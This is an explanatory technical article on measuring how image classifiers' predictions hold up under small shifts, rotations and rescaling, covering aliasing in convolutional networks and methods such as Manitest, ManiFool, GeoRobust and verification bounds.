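# Measuring the geometric invariance of image classifiers

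## What it means for a classifier to be invariant to small shifts and rotations

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list. Almost all classifiers in use are neural networks, which compute a score for every class. The class with the highest score is the top-1 prediction. ImageNet, the photograph collection researchers most often use to compare classifiers, has 1,000 classes.

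A classifier is geometrically invariant if its prediction stays the same when the image is slightly shifted, rotated or rescaled. For example, it should assign the same class to two photographs of a dog taken with the camera moved slightly between them. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) show that shifting an image by a single pixel often changes the prediction of a modern convolutional neural network, which slides the same small filters over every part of an image. How often this happens depends considerably on how the test is run. Researchers had long assumed that these networks were invariant to shifts by design, an idea Azulay and Weiss trace to Kunihiko Fukushima, who claimed the property in the 1980s for the neocognitron, an ancestor of these networks.

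### Moving and turning an image

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A translation moves its content sideways or up and down, a rotation turns it about the centre, and scaling enlarges or shrinks it. Four numbers describe a combination of all three: two for the shift, one for the angle and one for the scale. To compute the new image, a program takes each position in the new grid, finds the point of the old image that the transformation moves there, and copies its value.

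After a rotation by three degrees or a shift by half a pixel, nearly every pixel in the new image corresponds to a point between pixels in the original, so the tester has to choose a rule for interpolation. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, which also blurs the image a little. Sinc interpolation reconstructs the smooth signal that passes through all the pixel values and samples it at the new positions. Either way, the network receives an image that differs from the original by more than the shift or rotation. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, avoided this problem by testing only rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which map the pixel grid onto itself but don't test invariance to small rotations.

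The other choice is how to fill the border that a shift leaves empty. Moving an image's content three pixels to the right, for example, leaves an empty strip three pixels wide on the left.

- Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, filled it with zeros, that is, with black.
- Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, used cyclic shifts on small images, so that pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. On ImageNet he cut two slightly offset crops from a larger picture.
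- Azulay and Weiss shrank the picture and placed it at a random spot in a larger frame, either black or filled in from the neighbouring pixels, and also tested crops.
- Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, tiled copies of the image into a mosaic, moved the mosaic and cut out the centre.

Each way of shifting an image can affect the measurement. A cyclic shift loses no information, so any change in the prediction comes from the network alone, but it can move a dog's ear to the wrong side of the picture. Crops look natural, but their content differs slightly at the edges. Adding a black frame keeps the whole object in view but makes the image look unlike most training photographs.

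The way an image is shifted can even change which classifier looks best. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, measured accuracy under the most harmful shift for several vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of square patches. With offset crops, the plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy of the models they took from other groups. With sub-pixel shifts computed by bilinear interpolation, it did better than three hybrid designs that have convolutional features. The crops moved by up to six pixels and the interpolated shifts by at most one, so the size of the movement may explain part of the reversal. Even so, a ranking under one protocol is poor evidence of the ranking under another.

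### Agreement and correctness

Some notation helps from here on. Let *x* be an image and *y* its true label, and let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's top-1 prediction. A transformation is *t*, the transformed image is *t*(*x*), and *T* is the set of transformations that a measurement allows, with their ranges. The classifier is invariant on *x* over *T* if

*f*(*t*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for every *t* in *T*.

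The ranges matter because a large enough shift pushes any object out of the frame. One set that Michaeli and Soudry used contains every whole-pixel shift of up to six pixels in each direction, a total of 13 × 13 = 169 transformations, including the zero shift.

Invariance depends only on whether a classifier's prediction stays the same after a transformation, not on the true label *y*, so predictions can change while accuracy does not. Suppose that, out of a hundred images, a shift turns ten correct predictions into wrong ones and ten wrong ones into correct ones. Accuracy is unchanged, but the classifier's output has changed on a fifth of the images. Accuracy on the original and transformed images can differ by at most the share of images whose prediction changed, because a prediction can only go from right to wrong by changing.

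Invariance and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. Zhang trained a VGG network (a convolutional design from 2014) on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and tested blurring filters inside the network. With the widest filter, the network gave two randomly shifted copies of an image the same prediction 98.8 per cent of the time, up from 96.6 per cent without a filter, but its accuracy on shifted images fell from 93.8 to 93.2 per cent.

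The limiting case is a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs "teapot". It is perfectly invariant whatever transformations *T* contains, but its accuracy on a test set with 1,000 equally common classes is 0.1%. It gets the best possible score on any measure that relies on agreement alone. For instance, Fawzi and Frossard's score depends on the smallest transformation that changes the prediction, and no transformation changes this classifier's prediction. Including the classifier's confidence does not solve the problem. Deng and colleagues proposed a score that is zero when the two predictions differ and otherwise the geometric mean of the two confidence values, so a classifier that always outputs "teapot" with full confidence scores a perfect 1.

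Among networks trained to be accurate, invariance and accuracy tend to go together. Across 150 ImageNet models, Deng and colleagues found a strong linear relation between accuracy and their rotation invariance score, with correlations above 0.84. But this relation across models does not imply that a particular stable prediction is right. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested how well stability indicates correctness, using six mild perturbations per image. In every model family, across 201 evaluations on clean data, stability was worse than the network's own confidence at identifying wrong predictions. It did add information when noise or a deliberate attack had made the confidence misleading. Invariance should therefore be reported alongside accuracy.

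Invariance can also be a mistake when a transformation changes the correct label. A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, so a classifier that still outputs "6" is wrong. *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (Benton, Finzi and colleagues, 2020) describes the label of a 6 as rotationally invariant "up until it becomes a '9'". *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals* (2021) notes that a 1 becomes the Chinese character for "one" after a quarter turn. In *Self-supervised Label Augmentation via Input Transformations* (2019), a simple linear classifier trained to tell rotated 6s from rotated 9s had an error of 13 per cent when each digit kept its label through the rotation, and 1.1 per cent when every rotation had its own label.

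Which transformations belong in *T* depends on the task. Benton and colleagues built a data set from two video-game characters, with separate labels for upright and upside-down figures. Rotations of up to 45 degrees preserve the label, but a half turn changes it, so a network with complete rotation invariance built in would give both poses the same label. If every *t* in *T* preserves the true label, a classifier that is correct on all the transformed images is also invariant. An invariant classifier need not be correct, as the teapot classifier shows. Hardly anyone would dispute that shifts of a few pixels and rotations of a few degrees preserve the label in photographs of ordinary objects, which is why so much of the measurement focuses on them.

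With *T* settled, there are still four different things one might want to know:

- How far from *x* is the nearest *t* that changes the prediction?
- How often does one small fixed step, such as a shift by one pixel, change the prediction?
- How often does the classifier fail on average, over transformations drawn at random from *T*?
- Does it fail anywhere in *T*?

"Failure" may mean that the prediction changes or that it is wrong, and published figures use both definitions. Average and worst-case results can also differ greatly. If only one of 169 shifts causes a failure, the average barely changes, but the classifier still fails in the worst case.

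### Why convolutional networks are not invariant by design

Convolutional networks were expected to be invariant to translation because a convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position. When the image moves, the layer's output (its feature map) moves by the same amount, a property called equivariance. If the network then averages the final feature map over all positions, the result depends on how strongly a feature occurred but not on where. Azulay and Weiss prove that such a network is invariant to every translation of every image if each layer computes an output at every position, and so do Sundaramoorthi and Wang (2019) in *Translation Insensitive CNNs*. Practical networks don't meet this condition because computing every output would take too much memory and time. They subsample instead, so a layer with a stride of 2 keeps only every second value.

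Zhang's example shows what this does. Take a one-dimensional signal of eight values:

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

Max-pooling, a common way to shrink a feature map, replaces each window of values with the largest one. With a window size and stride of 2, the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 splits into the windows (0,0), (1,1), (0,0) and (1,1), and the output is 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the signal cyclically by one place gives 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. The windows are then (0,1), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,0), and the output is 1, 1, 1, 1, so the alternating pattern is lost. Averaging the output over positions does not restore invariance, since the average is 0.5 before the shift and 1 after it.

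Zhang splits pooling into two steps. The first takes the maximum of every neighbouring pair, without skipping any, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. This intermediate signal shifts along with the input. The second step keeps only every second value, and this causes the problem. The even places hold 0, 1, 0, 1 and the odd places hold 1, 1, 1, 1, so a one-pixel shift swaps one set for the other. This is an example of aliasing, the distortion that arises when a signal is sampled too coarsely for its fine detail. Aliasing also makes wagon wheels appear to turn backwards on film. The sampling theorem states that avoiding it requires a sampling rate of at least twice the highest frequency in the signal.

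The textbook remedy is to blur before subsampling. If each intermediate value becomes a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours, with weights ¼, ½ and ¼, the even places hold 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the odd places 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. These are much closer together, and their averages are now equal. In a deep network blurring helps only partly because, as Azulay and Weiss point out, the layers that follow are not linear and can bring the fine detail back. For example, a later unit that sets everything below 0.8 to zero would turn the even values into 0, 1, 0, 1 and the odd values into all zeros. Sundaramoorthi and Wang prove a weaker guarantee for networks with smooth filters, that the final features change by at most a constant times the size of the shift. A small shift can still change the label of a photograph that is close to the border between two classes.

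Fully connected layers, which come at the end of some networks such as VGG, can reduce shift invariance as well as subsampling, because they assign a separate weight to every position. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues replaced these layers in a VGG-16 with averaging at several depths. On a 160-class part of ImageNet, the average loss of accuracy relative to the centred image fell from 0.09 to 0.05 over shifts of up to 50 pixels. Vision transformers are not shift-invariant by design either, because a shift changes the contents of each patch and most of these models encode each patch's absolute position. Training on shifted copies of the images helps in every family of networks, but Azulay and Weiss found that the resulting stability is mostly confined to images that resemble the training set. An ordinary convolutional filter slides across the image without turning, so the architecture does not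 provide equivariance to rotation, whereas the argument for shift invariance starts from built-in equivariance to shifts.

### What the stride does to a test

Shifting the eight-value signal by two places instead of one gives the output 1, 0, 1, 0, which is the original pattern moved along by one place, with the same average. Any shift by a multiple of the stride also leaves the average unchanged. With several subsampling layers the strides multiply, so five layers of stride 2 give a total stride of 32. Apart from effects at the border, only shifts by a multiple of 32 pixels in both directions are then certain to preserve the averaged features. For InceptionResNetV2, which has a total subsampling factor of 60, Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 (60²) of the possible translations.

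Alabau-Bosque and colleagues showed this pattern in a simple network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. They tried pooling sizes of 2, 3 and 4 and measured accuracy at every shift. Accuracy peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling size and dropped in between. A tester who saves time by moving images in steps of 16 pixels will therefore test unusually favourable positions and may overstate the network's stability. A network is much less likely to pass by luck when the test uses shifts of one or a few pixels, including odd numbers, in both directions.

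A network can keep the same prediction under every whole-pixel shift and still change it when the image moves by a fraction of a pixel. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) describes adaptive polyphase sampling among the remedies for aliasing. This method keeps whichever subsampled version of the signal has the most energy. In Zhang's example that is always 1, 1, 1, 1, whichever way the input has moved. Michaeli and Soudry built the method into a small transformer with convolutional layers and tested it with random cyclic shifts. Under whole-pixel shifts, its prediction stayed the same on 100 per cent of the images, against 83.7 per cent for the unmodified model. Under half-pixel shifts, the modified network's prediction stayed the same on only 87.5 per cent.

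## The smallest transformation that changes the prediction

A direct way to measure invariance is to transform an image by increasing amounts until the classifier's top-1 prediction changes, and to record the size of that transformation. Fawzi and Frossard built Manitest on this idea in 2015. Their method needs only the predictions, so it works for any classifier, and it covers shifts, rotations and changes of scale, alone or combined.

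Write *e* for the identity, the transformation that leaves the image as it is, and *d*(*e*, *t*) for the distance from the identity to another transformation *t*. For one image *x*, Manitest computes

Δ(*x*) = the smallest value of *d*(*e*, *t*) / ‖*x*‖ among all *t* in *T* for which *f*(*t*(*x*)) ≠ *f*(*x*).

The norm ‖*x*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Doubling an image's brightness doubles both the distance and the norm, so dividing by the norm cancels the change. A classifier's invariance score is the average of Δ(*x*) over a sample of images, and it depends on how distance is defined. A higher score means a more invariant classifier.

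### Why the distance follows a path

Parameters are a poor way to compare the sizes of two transformations, because a shift is measured in pixels and a rotation in degrees, with no natural conversion between them. Going by the numbers alone, a rotation of 10 degrees is larger than a shift of 3 pixels, but the same rotation is 0.17 in radians, which is smaller. Parameters also don't reflect how much the image changes. Rotating a white disc about its centre by 90 degrees changes nothing, while the same rotation changes a picture of a pencil considerably.

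Comparing pixels avoids both problems but creates another. If a white square of 10 by 10 pixels, each with the value 1, moves sideways by one pixel on a wide black background, one column of 10 pixels turns black and another turns white. The pixel distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, is therefore √20 ≈ 4.47. Moving the square by *s* pixels gives √(20*s*) until *s* reaches 10. From then on the old and new squares no longer overlap, and the distance stays at √200 ≈ 14.1 however far the square moves. Fawzi and Frossard make the same point with an object and two moved copies, neither of which overlaps the original. One copy has moved slightly and the other has moved and turned a long way, but both have the same pixel distance from the original.

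Their solution is to measure the length of a path of small transformations that takes the image from its original position to its new one. The length is the sum of the pixel distances between neighbouring images on the path. The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest such path that passes only through transformed versions of the image. For the square, each pixel of movement adds 4.47 to this distance. The norm of the image is √100 = 10, so the normalised distance grows by 0.447 per pixel.

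| Shift of the square (pixels) | Pixel distance | Path length | Path length divided by the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 0.447 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 22.4 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 44.7 | 4.47 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 89.4 | 8.94 |

The size of the steps does not affect the path length here because the shifts use bilinear interpolation. A half-pixel shift changes 20 pixels by 0.5 each, which is a distance of √5 ≈ 2.24, so two such steps add up to 4.47, the same as one full-pixel step. For an ideal square with perfectly sharp edges, two half steps would add up to 6.32 and four quarter steps to 8.94, and the length would grow without limit as the steps became finer. The definition of path length excludes such edges because it assumes that the image changes smoothly along the path.

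With several parameters, the cost of a small step also depends on its direction. Manitest records these costs in a square matrix *G*(*t*) with one row and one column for each parameter, calculated from how quickly the pixels change as each parameter changes. For sideways shifts of the square, *G* is the single number 20, the square of 4.47. If γ(*s*) is a path through the transformations, with *s* running from 0 to 1 and γ′(*s*) the rate at which the parameters change, its length is

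*L*(γ) = ∫ √( γ′(*s*)ᵀ *G*(γ(*s*)) γ′(*s*) ) d*s*.

The geodesic distance is the smallest *L* over all paths from *e* to *t*.

### How Manitest finds the nearest change

Manitest lays a regular grid over the parameters, with one node for each combination of shift, angle and scale. It then uses the Fast Marching algorithm to compute distances outwards from the identity transformation. Each node has a provisional distance *U* and a tag, "known" or "unknown".

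1. At the start, the identity has *U* = 0, every other node has *U* = ∞, and all nodes are unknown.
2. The algorithm picks the unknown node with the smallest *U* and tags it as known. Its distance is now final.
3. It transforms the image accordingly and runs the classifier. If the prediction differs from the original one, the search ends and Δ(*x*) is this node's *U* divided by ‖*x*‖.
4. If the prediction is the same, the algorithm updates each unknown neighbour. The neighbour keeps its current value unless a route through the new known node is shorter.
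5. The search returns to step 2.

The algorithm settles nodes in order of increasing distance, so the first change of prediction it finds is also the nearest one on the grid. Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm works similarly, but its paths must follow the grid's edges. On a square grid, a path one unit right and one unit up has length 2, while the straight line has length about 1.41. Fast Marching reduces this overestimate in step 4 by also considering paths that enter a neighbour from a point between two known nodes.

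The computation needed rises steeply with the number of parameters. Fawzi and Frossard used steps of half a pixel for shifts, π/20 radians (9 degrees) for rotations and 0.1 for scale. With these steps, shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction need 13 × 13 = 169 nodes. Adding seven angles from −27 to 27 degrees raises the total to 1,183, and adding seven scales from 0.7 to 1.3 raises it to 8,281. Manitest creates nodes only as the search reaches them, so it needs little computation when a small transformation changes the prediction. Fawzi and Frossard capped the search at 50,000 iterations, but none of their experiments reached that limit.

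Fast Marching's computed distances are guaranteed to approach the true ones as the grid becomes finer if a small step has the same length in every direction. Manitest can't fully rely on this guarantee because images rarely meet the condition. For a white bar 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall, roughly a handwritten 1, a one-pixel shift has length √40 ≈ 6.3 sideways but only 2 vertically. Metrics like this are called anisotropic, and for them the algorithm may not converge to the right answer. Fawzi and Frossard concede that their metrics exceed the theoretical limit even close to the identity, but report that the estimates are accurate in practice when the steps are small enough.

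### What Manitest measured

Fawzi and Frossard compared four classifiers on the MNIST digits. Two are support vector machines, which separate classes by a boundary with the widest possible margin. One of these is linear, and the other uses an RBF kernel, which allows curved boundaries. The third classifier is a convolutional network with two hidden layers. The fourth is based on the scattering transform, a cascade of fixed filters and averaging designed to tolerate small deformations.

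| | Linear SVM | RBF SVM | Convolutional network | Scattering classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error (per cent) | 8.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Score, translations | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Score, scale and rotation | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Score, all combined | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The convolutional network and the scattering classifier make almost the same number of errors, but the scattering classifier tolerates clearly larger translations. For scale and rotation, the convolutional network scores higher, but only by 0.1. The combined scores are the lowest in every column because the combined set contains all the transformations in the other two, and adding transformations can only bring the nearest failure closer. Two scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same set.

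Fawzi and Frossard added randomly transformed copies of the digits to the training data, with shifts of up to 3 pixels, scales between 0.7 and 1.3 and rotations of up to 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). This raised the RBF support vector machine's combined score by around 50 per cent, putting it ahead of the convolutional network and level with the scattering classifier. Neither of those was trained on the extra data, so the result shows how much invariance a classifier can learn from examples, not that the support vector machine is the better design.

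They also trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers on CIFAR-10, with test errors of 35.6, 25.0 and 22.7 per cent. The invariance score rose with every added layer for all three sets of transformations. The increase was large from two to three layers, although the error fell by only 2.3 points. For images with average or below-average scores, the smallest transformation that changed the three-layer network's prediction was hardly visible.

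Fawzi and Frossard also note that scores on CIFAR-10 are much smaller than on MNIST, and suggest that invariance is harder to achieve there. Part of the gap may come from the normalisation. Suppose the white square on black is inverted, so that a black square moves across a white background of 28 by 28 pixels, with white filling the border. The path length is still 4.47 for each pixel the square moves, but the norm is now √684 ≈ 26.2, so the normalised distance per pixel drops from 0.447 to 0.171. Photographs generally have larger norms than digits on black, which lowers the normalised distance, but they also have more edges, which raises it. The normalisation can therefore distort comparisons across data sets, but not comparisons between classifiers on the same images.

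### ManiFool follows the gradient

Manitest's grid takes too much computation for large networks and many parameters. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) replaces the grid with ManiFool, a search that takes a few steps, each chosen to move towards a change of prediction. ManiFool keeps Manitest's definition of Δ(*x*) and changes only how it searches for the transformation.

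Suppose the network predicts "horse" and the search is for a transformation that makes it predict "dog". Let *g* be the horse score minus the dog score, which is positive at the start. Each round of the search has four parts.

- **Gradient.** ManiFool computes the gradient of *g*, which gives the change in each pixel that would raise *g* fastest. The opposite change lowers *g* fastest. Usually it looks like faint noise, and no shift or rotation could produce it.
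- **Projection.** The search therefore finds the small movement that comes closest to the desired change. Let *J* be a matrix with one column per parameter, where each column holds the change in every pixel when that parameter increases slightly. The movement is *u* = −(*J*ᵀ*J*)⁻¹*J*ᵀ∇*g*. Geometrically, this projects the gradient onto the tangent space, the flat space that touches the curved set of transformed images at the current image. The matrix *J*ᵀ*J* is the same *G* that Manitest uses to measure distance.
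- **Retraction.** Simply adding the projected change to the pixels would leave the set of transformed images. For a large rotation, it would produce a ghostly mixture of light and dark copies instead of a turned picture. ManiFool converts *u* into a genuine transformation by means of the matrix exponential, and applies that to the image. An operation that brings a step back to the curved set in this way is called a retraction.
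- **Stopping rule.** If the prediction is still "horse", the next round starts from the new image. If it has changed, even to a class other than "dog", the search stops and combines all the steps into one transformation.

ManiFool chooses the length of each step to lower *g* as much as possible, and adds a fraction of the previous step to reduce the risk of getting stuck. It repeats the search for each of the most probable rival classes and keeps the result with the smallest distance. To calculate that distance without a grid, it treats the direct path from the original to the transformed image as the shortest, cuts this path into short pieces and adds up their lengths.

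Kanbak and colleagues compared both methods on 1,000 MNIST images and a network with two convolutional layers. They calculated all distances with the direct path, so the scores differ only because the searches found different transformations.

| Transformations | Parameters | ManiFool score | Manitest score | ManiFool time per image | Manitest time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2 | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.6 s | 2.7 s |
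| Rotation and translation | 3 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 3.6 s | 23.9 s |
| Scaling and translation | 3 | 1.41 | 1.32 | 6.2 s | 34.6 s |
| All three | 4 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 3.1 s | 29.5 s |

With four parameters, ManiFool was more than nine times as fast as Manitest. At 29.5 seconds an image, Manitest would need about 41 hours for 5,000 images, even with a tiny network that classifies digits.

ManiFool's scores are higher than Manitest's in every row, by 9 per cent for translations, but this doesn't mean that the network is more invariant than Manitest found. If a search misses the nearest transformation that changes the prediction, it reports a distance that is too large. Apart from errors in calculating the distance, it never reports one that is too small, so averaging over images cannot cancel the error. Manitest's scores can also be too high, because a closer transformation that changes the prediction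 may lie between its nodes.

The bias matters most when it differs from one network to another. A gradient search works well when a network's scores change smoothly with the angle, but many small bumps in the scores can trap the search far from the nearest failure and make the network appear more invariant than it is. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier experiments in which gradient-based attacks did poorly at finding harmful geometric transformations because the landscape has many local dips. A ManiFool score is therefore best read as an upper limit on the true invariance score.

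### Smallest and random transformations on ImageNet

With the faster search, Kanbak and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet, in what they believed was the first quantitative study of geometric invariance at that scale. They used 5,000 random validation images and seven convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2015: AlexNet, three depths of VGG and three depths of ResNet, a design with shortcut connections between layers. Within the VGG and ResNet families, deeper networks were more invariant. Across families, neither depth nor number of parameters consistently predicted invariance. ResNet-18 was less invariant than VGG-16 despite having more layers, and VGG-16 was less invariant than ResNet-50 despite having more parameters.

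Kanbak and colleagues then computed a second score for the same networks, the smallest geodesic distance *r* at which a random transformation changes the prediction with a probability of at least one half. They tested ten random transformations per image at each distance.

To draw random transformations of equal geodesic distance, the program described in the supplement to *Geometric robustness of deep networks* picks a random direction in the tangent space and moves along it until the path has the required length. If a direction can't reach that length, the program discards it and draws again. A rotation, for instance, reaches its limit at 180 degrees, and an image enlarged enough becomes a single colour that further enlargement can't change. For the same path length, a picture that barely changes under rotation will get larger rotations than a detailed one.

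The two scores correlate across the seven networks but don't rank them identically. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 withstood random transformations better than the VGG networks did, but the smallest transformations did not reproduce this ordering. The two scores can easily rank a pair of networks in opposite orders. Suppose that network A fails only when the white square moves between 1 and 1.5 pixels to the left, while network B fails whenever the square moves more than 3 pixels in any direction. The smallest harmful shift has a distance of 0.447 for A and 1.34 for B, so B looks more invariant. But hardly any random shift makes A fail, while every shift beyond 3 pixels makes B fail, so A is far better by the random score.

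The more relevant of the two rankings depends on how images move in use. Kanbak and colleagues preferred the smallest transformation because they had in mind sensitive applications, where a single failure can have serious consequences. Their ranking is now mainly of historical interest, since newer designs have overtaken all seven networks on ImageNet.

### Training on the transformations that ManiFool finds

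Kanbak and colleagues tested whether training on images transformed by ManiFool makes a network more invariant. They started with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which had an invariance score of 1.13 for affine transformations (combinations of shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing). They then trained it for a few more passes through the data, replacing the training images with versions that ManiFool had transformed until the prediction changed. The score rose to 1.78 after the first extra pass. Random transformations with a typical ManiFool distance raised it to only 1.55, and after an extra pass on ordinary images it was 1.10.

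Kanbak and colleagues computed these scores with the same search that produced the training examples. The network may have learned partly to resist this particular search, so the real gain may be smaller than the rise from 1.13 to 1.78. Their other test is more convincing because it doesn't use ManiFool's search. At a geodesic distance of 2.5, the rate at which random transformations changed the prediction fell by more than 20 per cent after the extra training. The extra training also lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by 0.6 per cent.

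*Data Augmentation with Manifold Exploring Geometric Transformations for Increased Performance and Robustness* (2019) applied the same idea to medical images, using ManiFool's output to train classifiers for skin lesions and for tumours in mammograms. This improved accuracy on the original test images more than other common augmentation methods did. The classifiers also became more robust to random transformations and to images from an unseen data set. These results are useful because they measure how the extra training affects accuracy on new data, which the invariance score alone cannot show.

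### Failures between the grid points

Manitest's rotation step of 9 degrees is coarse. Suppose a classifier gets an image right at 0, 9 and 18 degrees but fails at 27 degrees and everywhere between 2 and 4 degrees. A search over rotations alone checks only multiples of 9, so it would report the nearest failure at 27 degrees instead of 2. It would miss the failure that matters most, since a 3-degree camera tilt is common. Fast Marching's interpolation doesn't help, because it estimates distances between nodes without running the classifier there.

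A 1-degree step would catch this case, but it needs nine times as many angles, and so nine times as many nodes in a search over all four parameters. ManiFool has no fixed grid and can stop at 3 degrees, but it checks the prediction only at the end of each step, so it may jump over a narrow failing range. It may also never move towards that range.

Wang and colleagues' tool, GeoRobust, searches fixed ranges of rotation, shift and scale for the most harmful combination, defined as the one that gives the lowest difference between the true class's score and the highest rival score. If that lowest difference is above zero, no transformation within the ranges changes a correct prediction. The search evaluates the network at the centre of the whole range, splits the range into thirds, and continues with the resulting boxes that could still contain a lower value, given how steeply the difference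 has changed so far. It also keeps splitting the largest boxes, so it eventually visits every region. A tester could look for the smallest transformation that changes the prediction by repeating the search with gradually wider ranges.

GeoRobust is guaranteed to come within a chosen tolerance of the true minimum after a finite number of evaluations, provided that the network's output changes at a limited rate. In practice the user also limits the number of evaluations and how small the boxes may become, and the tool estimates the rate of change from the points it has tried, so it can still miss a sharp dip between those points. Wang and colleagues report that the search takes a few seconds per image for a ResNet-50. Among 18 ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers, networks with more parameters tended to be more robust, and extra depth helped more than extra width. The finding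 on depth agrees with results from Manitest and ManiFool on older networks.

Verification methods also cover the transformations between grid points, but they are limited to smaller networks. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calculates upper and lower bounds on every pixel's value over a whole interval of angles, shifts or scales. If the network's prediction holds for all pixel values within the bounds, then no transformation in the interval can change it. On benchmarks built from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method settled up to 32 per cent more cases than earlier ones. Unlike a search, such a proof gives a distance below which no transformation changes the prediction. Together with ManiFool's upper limit, this would bracket the true Δ(*x*), at least for networks small enough to verify.

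### What an average leaves out

An invariance score is a mean of distances that vary widely between images. The supplement to *Geometric robustness of deep networks* shows thirty images with the transformations that fooled a ResNet-18, at distances from 0.03 to 7.47. Ten of the images had undergone combinations of shifts, rotations and scaling, with a mean distance of 3.8. The label of one changed to "patio" at a distance of only 0.11, while another became "baseball" at 7.47. The images are illustrations, so their mean is not an estimate for the network. Still, the mean gives no hint that one image in the group fails after an almost invisible movement. In Fawzi and Frossard's experiments, a linear support vector machine had an average score of 0.8 for scale and rotation, but a change with a distance of 0.05 was enough to fool it on a handwritten 4.

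Reporting the share of images still classified correctly at each distance would solve this problem. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends plotting this share against the size of the permitted change for a related type of test, in which an attacker alters pixel values directly. The data come from searches for the smallest harmful change. Manitest and ManiFool produce the same kind of data for geometric transformations, so a tester could draw the curve without running more tests.

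The invariance score is the area under this curve, because the mean of a quantity that can't be negative equals the area under the curve that gives the share of cases above each value. Two networks can therefore have equal scores and very different curves. Suppose every image has a distance of 2.0 in one network, while in the other network, half the images have a distance of 0.1 and half have 3.9. Both networks score 2.0. At a distance of 0.5, the first still gives every image its original prediction, but the second has changed its prediction on half of them. The first network is safer for a user worried about small movements.

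### Units and labels

A score of 1.7 is hard to interpret because the transformation it corresponds to depends on the image. For the white square on black, it is a sideways shift of 3.8 pixels. For the inverted version of the same picture, it is a shift of nearly 10 pixels, and no rotation of a plain disc would reach it. This is by design, since the score measures how much the picture changes, but it means readers can't use the score to work out how many degrees of camera tilt a system can tolerate. The search does find a specific angle, shift and scale for each image, and publishing these with the distance would make the score much easier to interpret.

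The definition also doesn't check that the true label survives, so a 6 rotated into a 9 counts as a failure even when the classifier correctly answers "9". This hardly matters for failures at very small distances, where the image looks the same as before, but it matters more for high scores. Fawzi and Frossard judged that a person would probably still recognise the transformed versions of the highest-scoring CIFAR-10 images, though the changes were easy to see. The same can't be assumed for digits with unlimited rotation. Limiting the ranges in *T* beforehand is the simplest safeguard.

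### From the nearest failure to likely failures

A year after proposing Manitest, Fawzi and Frossard (2016) introduced a measure in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers* that again uses the true label and no longer searches for a minimum. They define a probability distribution over transformations, in which mild ones are likely and severe ones rare. They draw transformations from it, apply them to an image and average the classifier's confidence in the correct class. The global score is the mean over images. It lies between 0 and 1, which makes it far easier to interpret than a geodesic distance, and a classifier that always predicts the same class would score badly.

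For their MNIST experiments, Fawzi and Frossard still used Manitest's geodesic distance, in approximate form, to choose the distribution of transformations. The more a transformation changed the image by this measure, the less likely it was. A parameter α controls the severity. A network with one hidden layer scored 0.90 on mild transformations (α = 100) and 0.30 on severe ones (α = 10). Dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, cut this network's test error from 1.26 to 0.88 per cent but left its scores almost unchanged, at 0.90 and 0.31. Training on randomly shifted digits raised the scores to 0.93 and 0.44. The best scores, 0.96 and 0.53, came from a network with two hidden layers and a spatial transformer, a module that learns to straighten the image before classification.

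Even with a score of 0.96, a classifier can fail in ways that a person would find absurd. Fawzi and Frossard searched for such failures with a random walk that spends most of its time among transformations that are both likely and harmful. Fairly small transformations of a handwritten 2 made the best network classify it as a 7, an 8 or a 3. The random walk found several kinds of failure for this image, whereas ManiFool would have returned only the nearest one.

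On ImageNet, Fawzi and Frossard divided each image into cells and moved the cells by slightly different amounts, which bends the image smoothly. VGG-CNN-S, the shallowest of the four networks, scored 0.62, while GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 scored 0.67, 0.68 and 0.68. Each score is based on 200 images with 100 transformations each. The paper's formula for the accuracy of such estimates puts the error below 0.01 with 95 per cent probability, but it treats all 20,000 results as independent, and results for the same image are not. If a network recognises half the images under every transformation and the other half under none, more transformations per image add no information about the score. Counting only the 200 images, the same formula gives an error bound of about 0.10. The true error is probably smaller, but this bound is too loose to establish that VGG-CNN-S was worse than the others.

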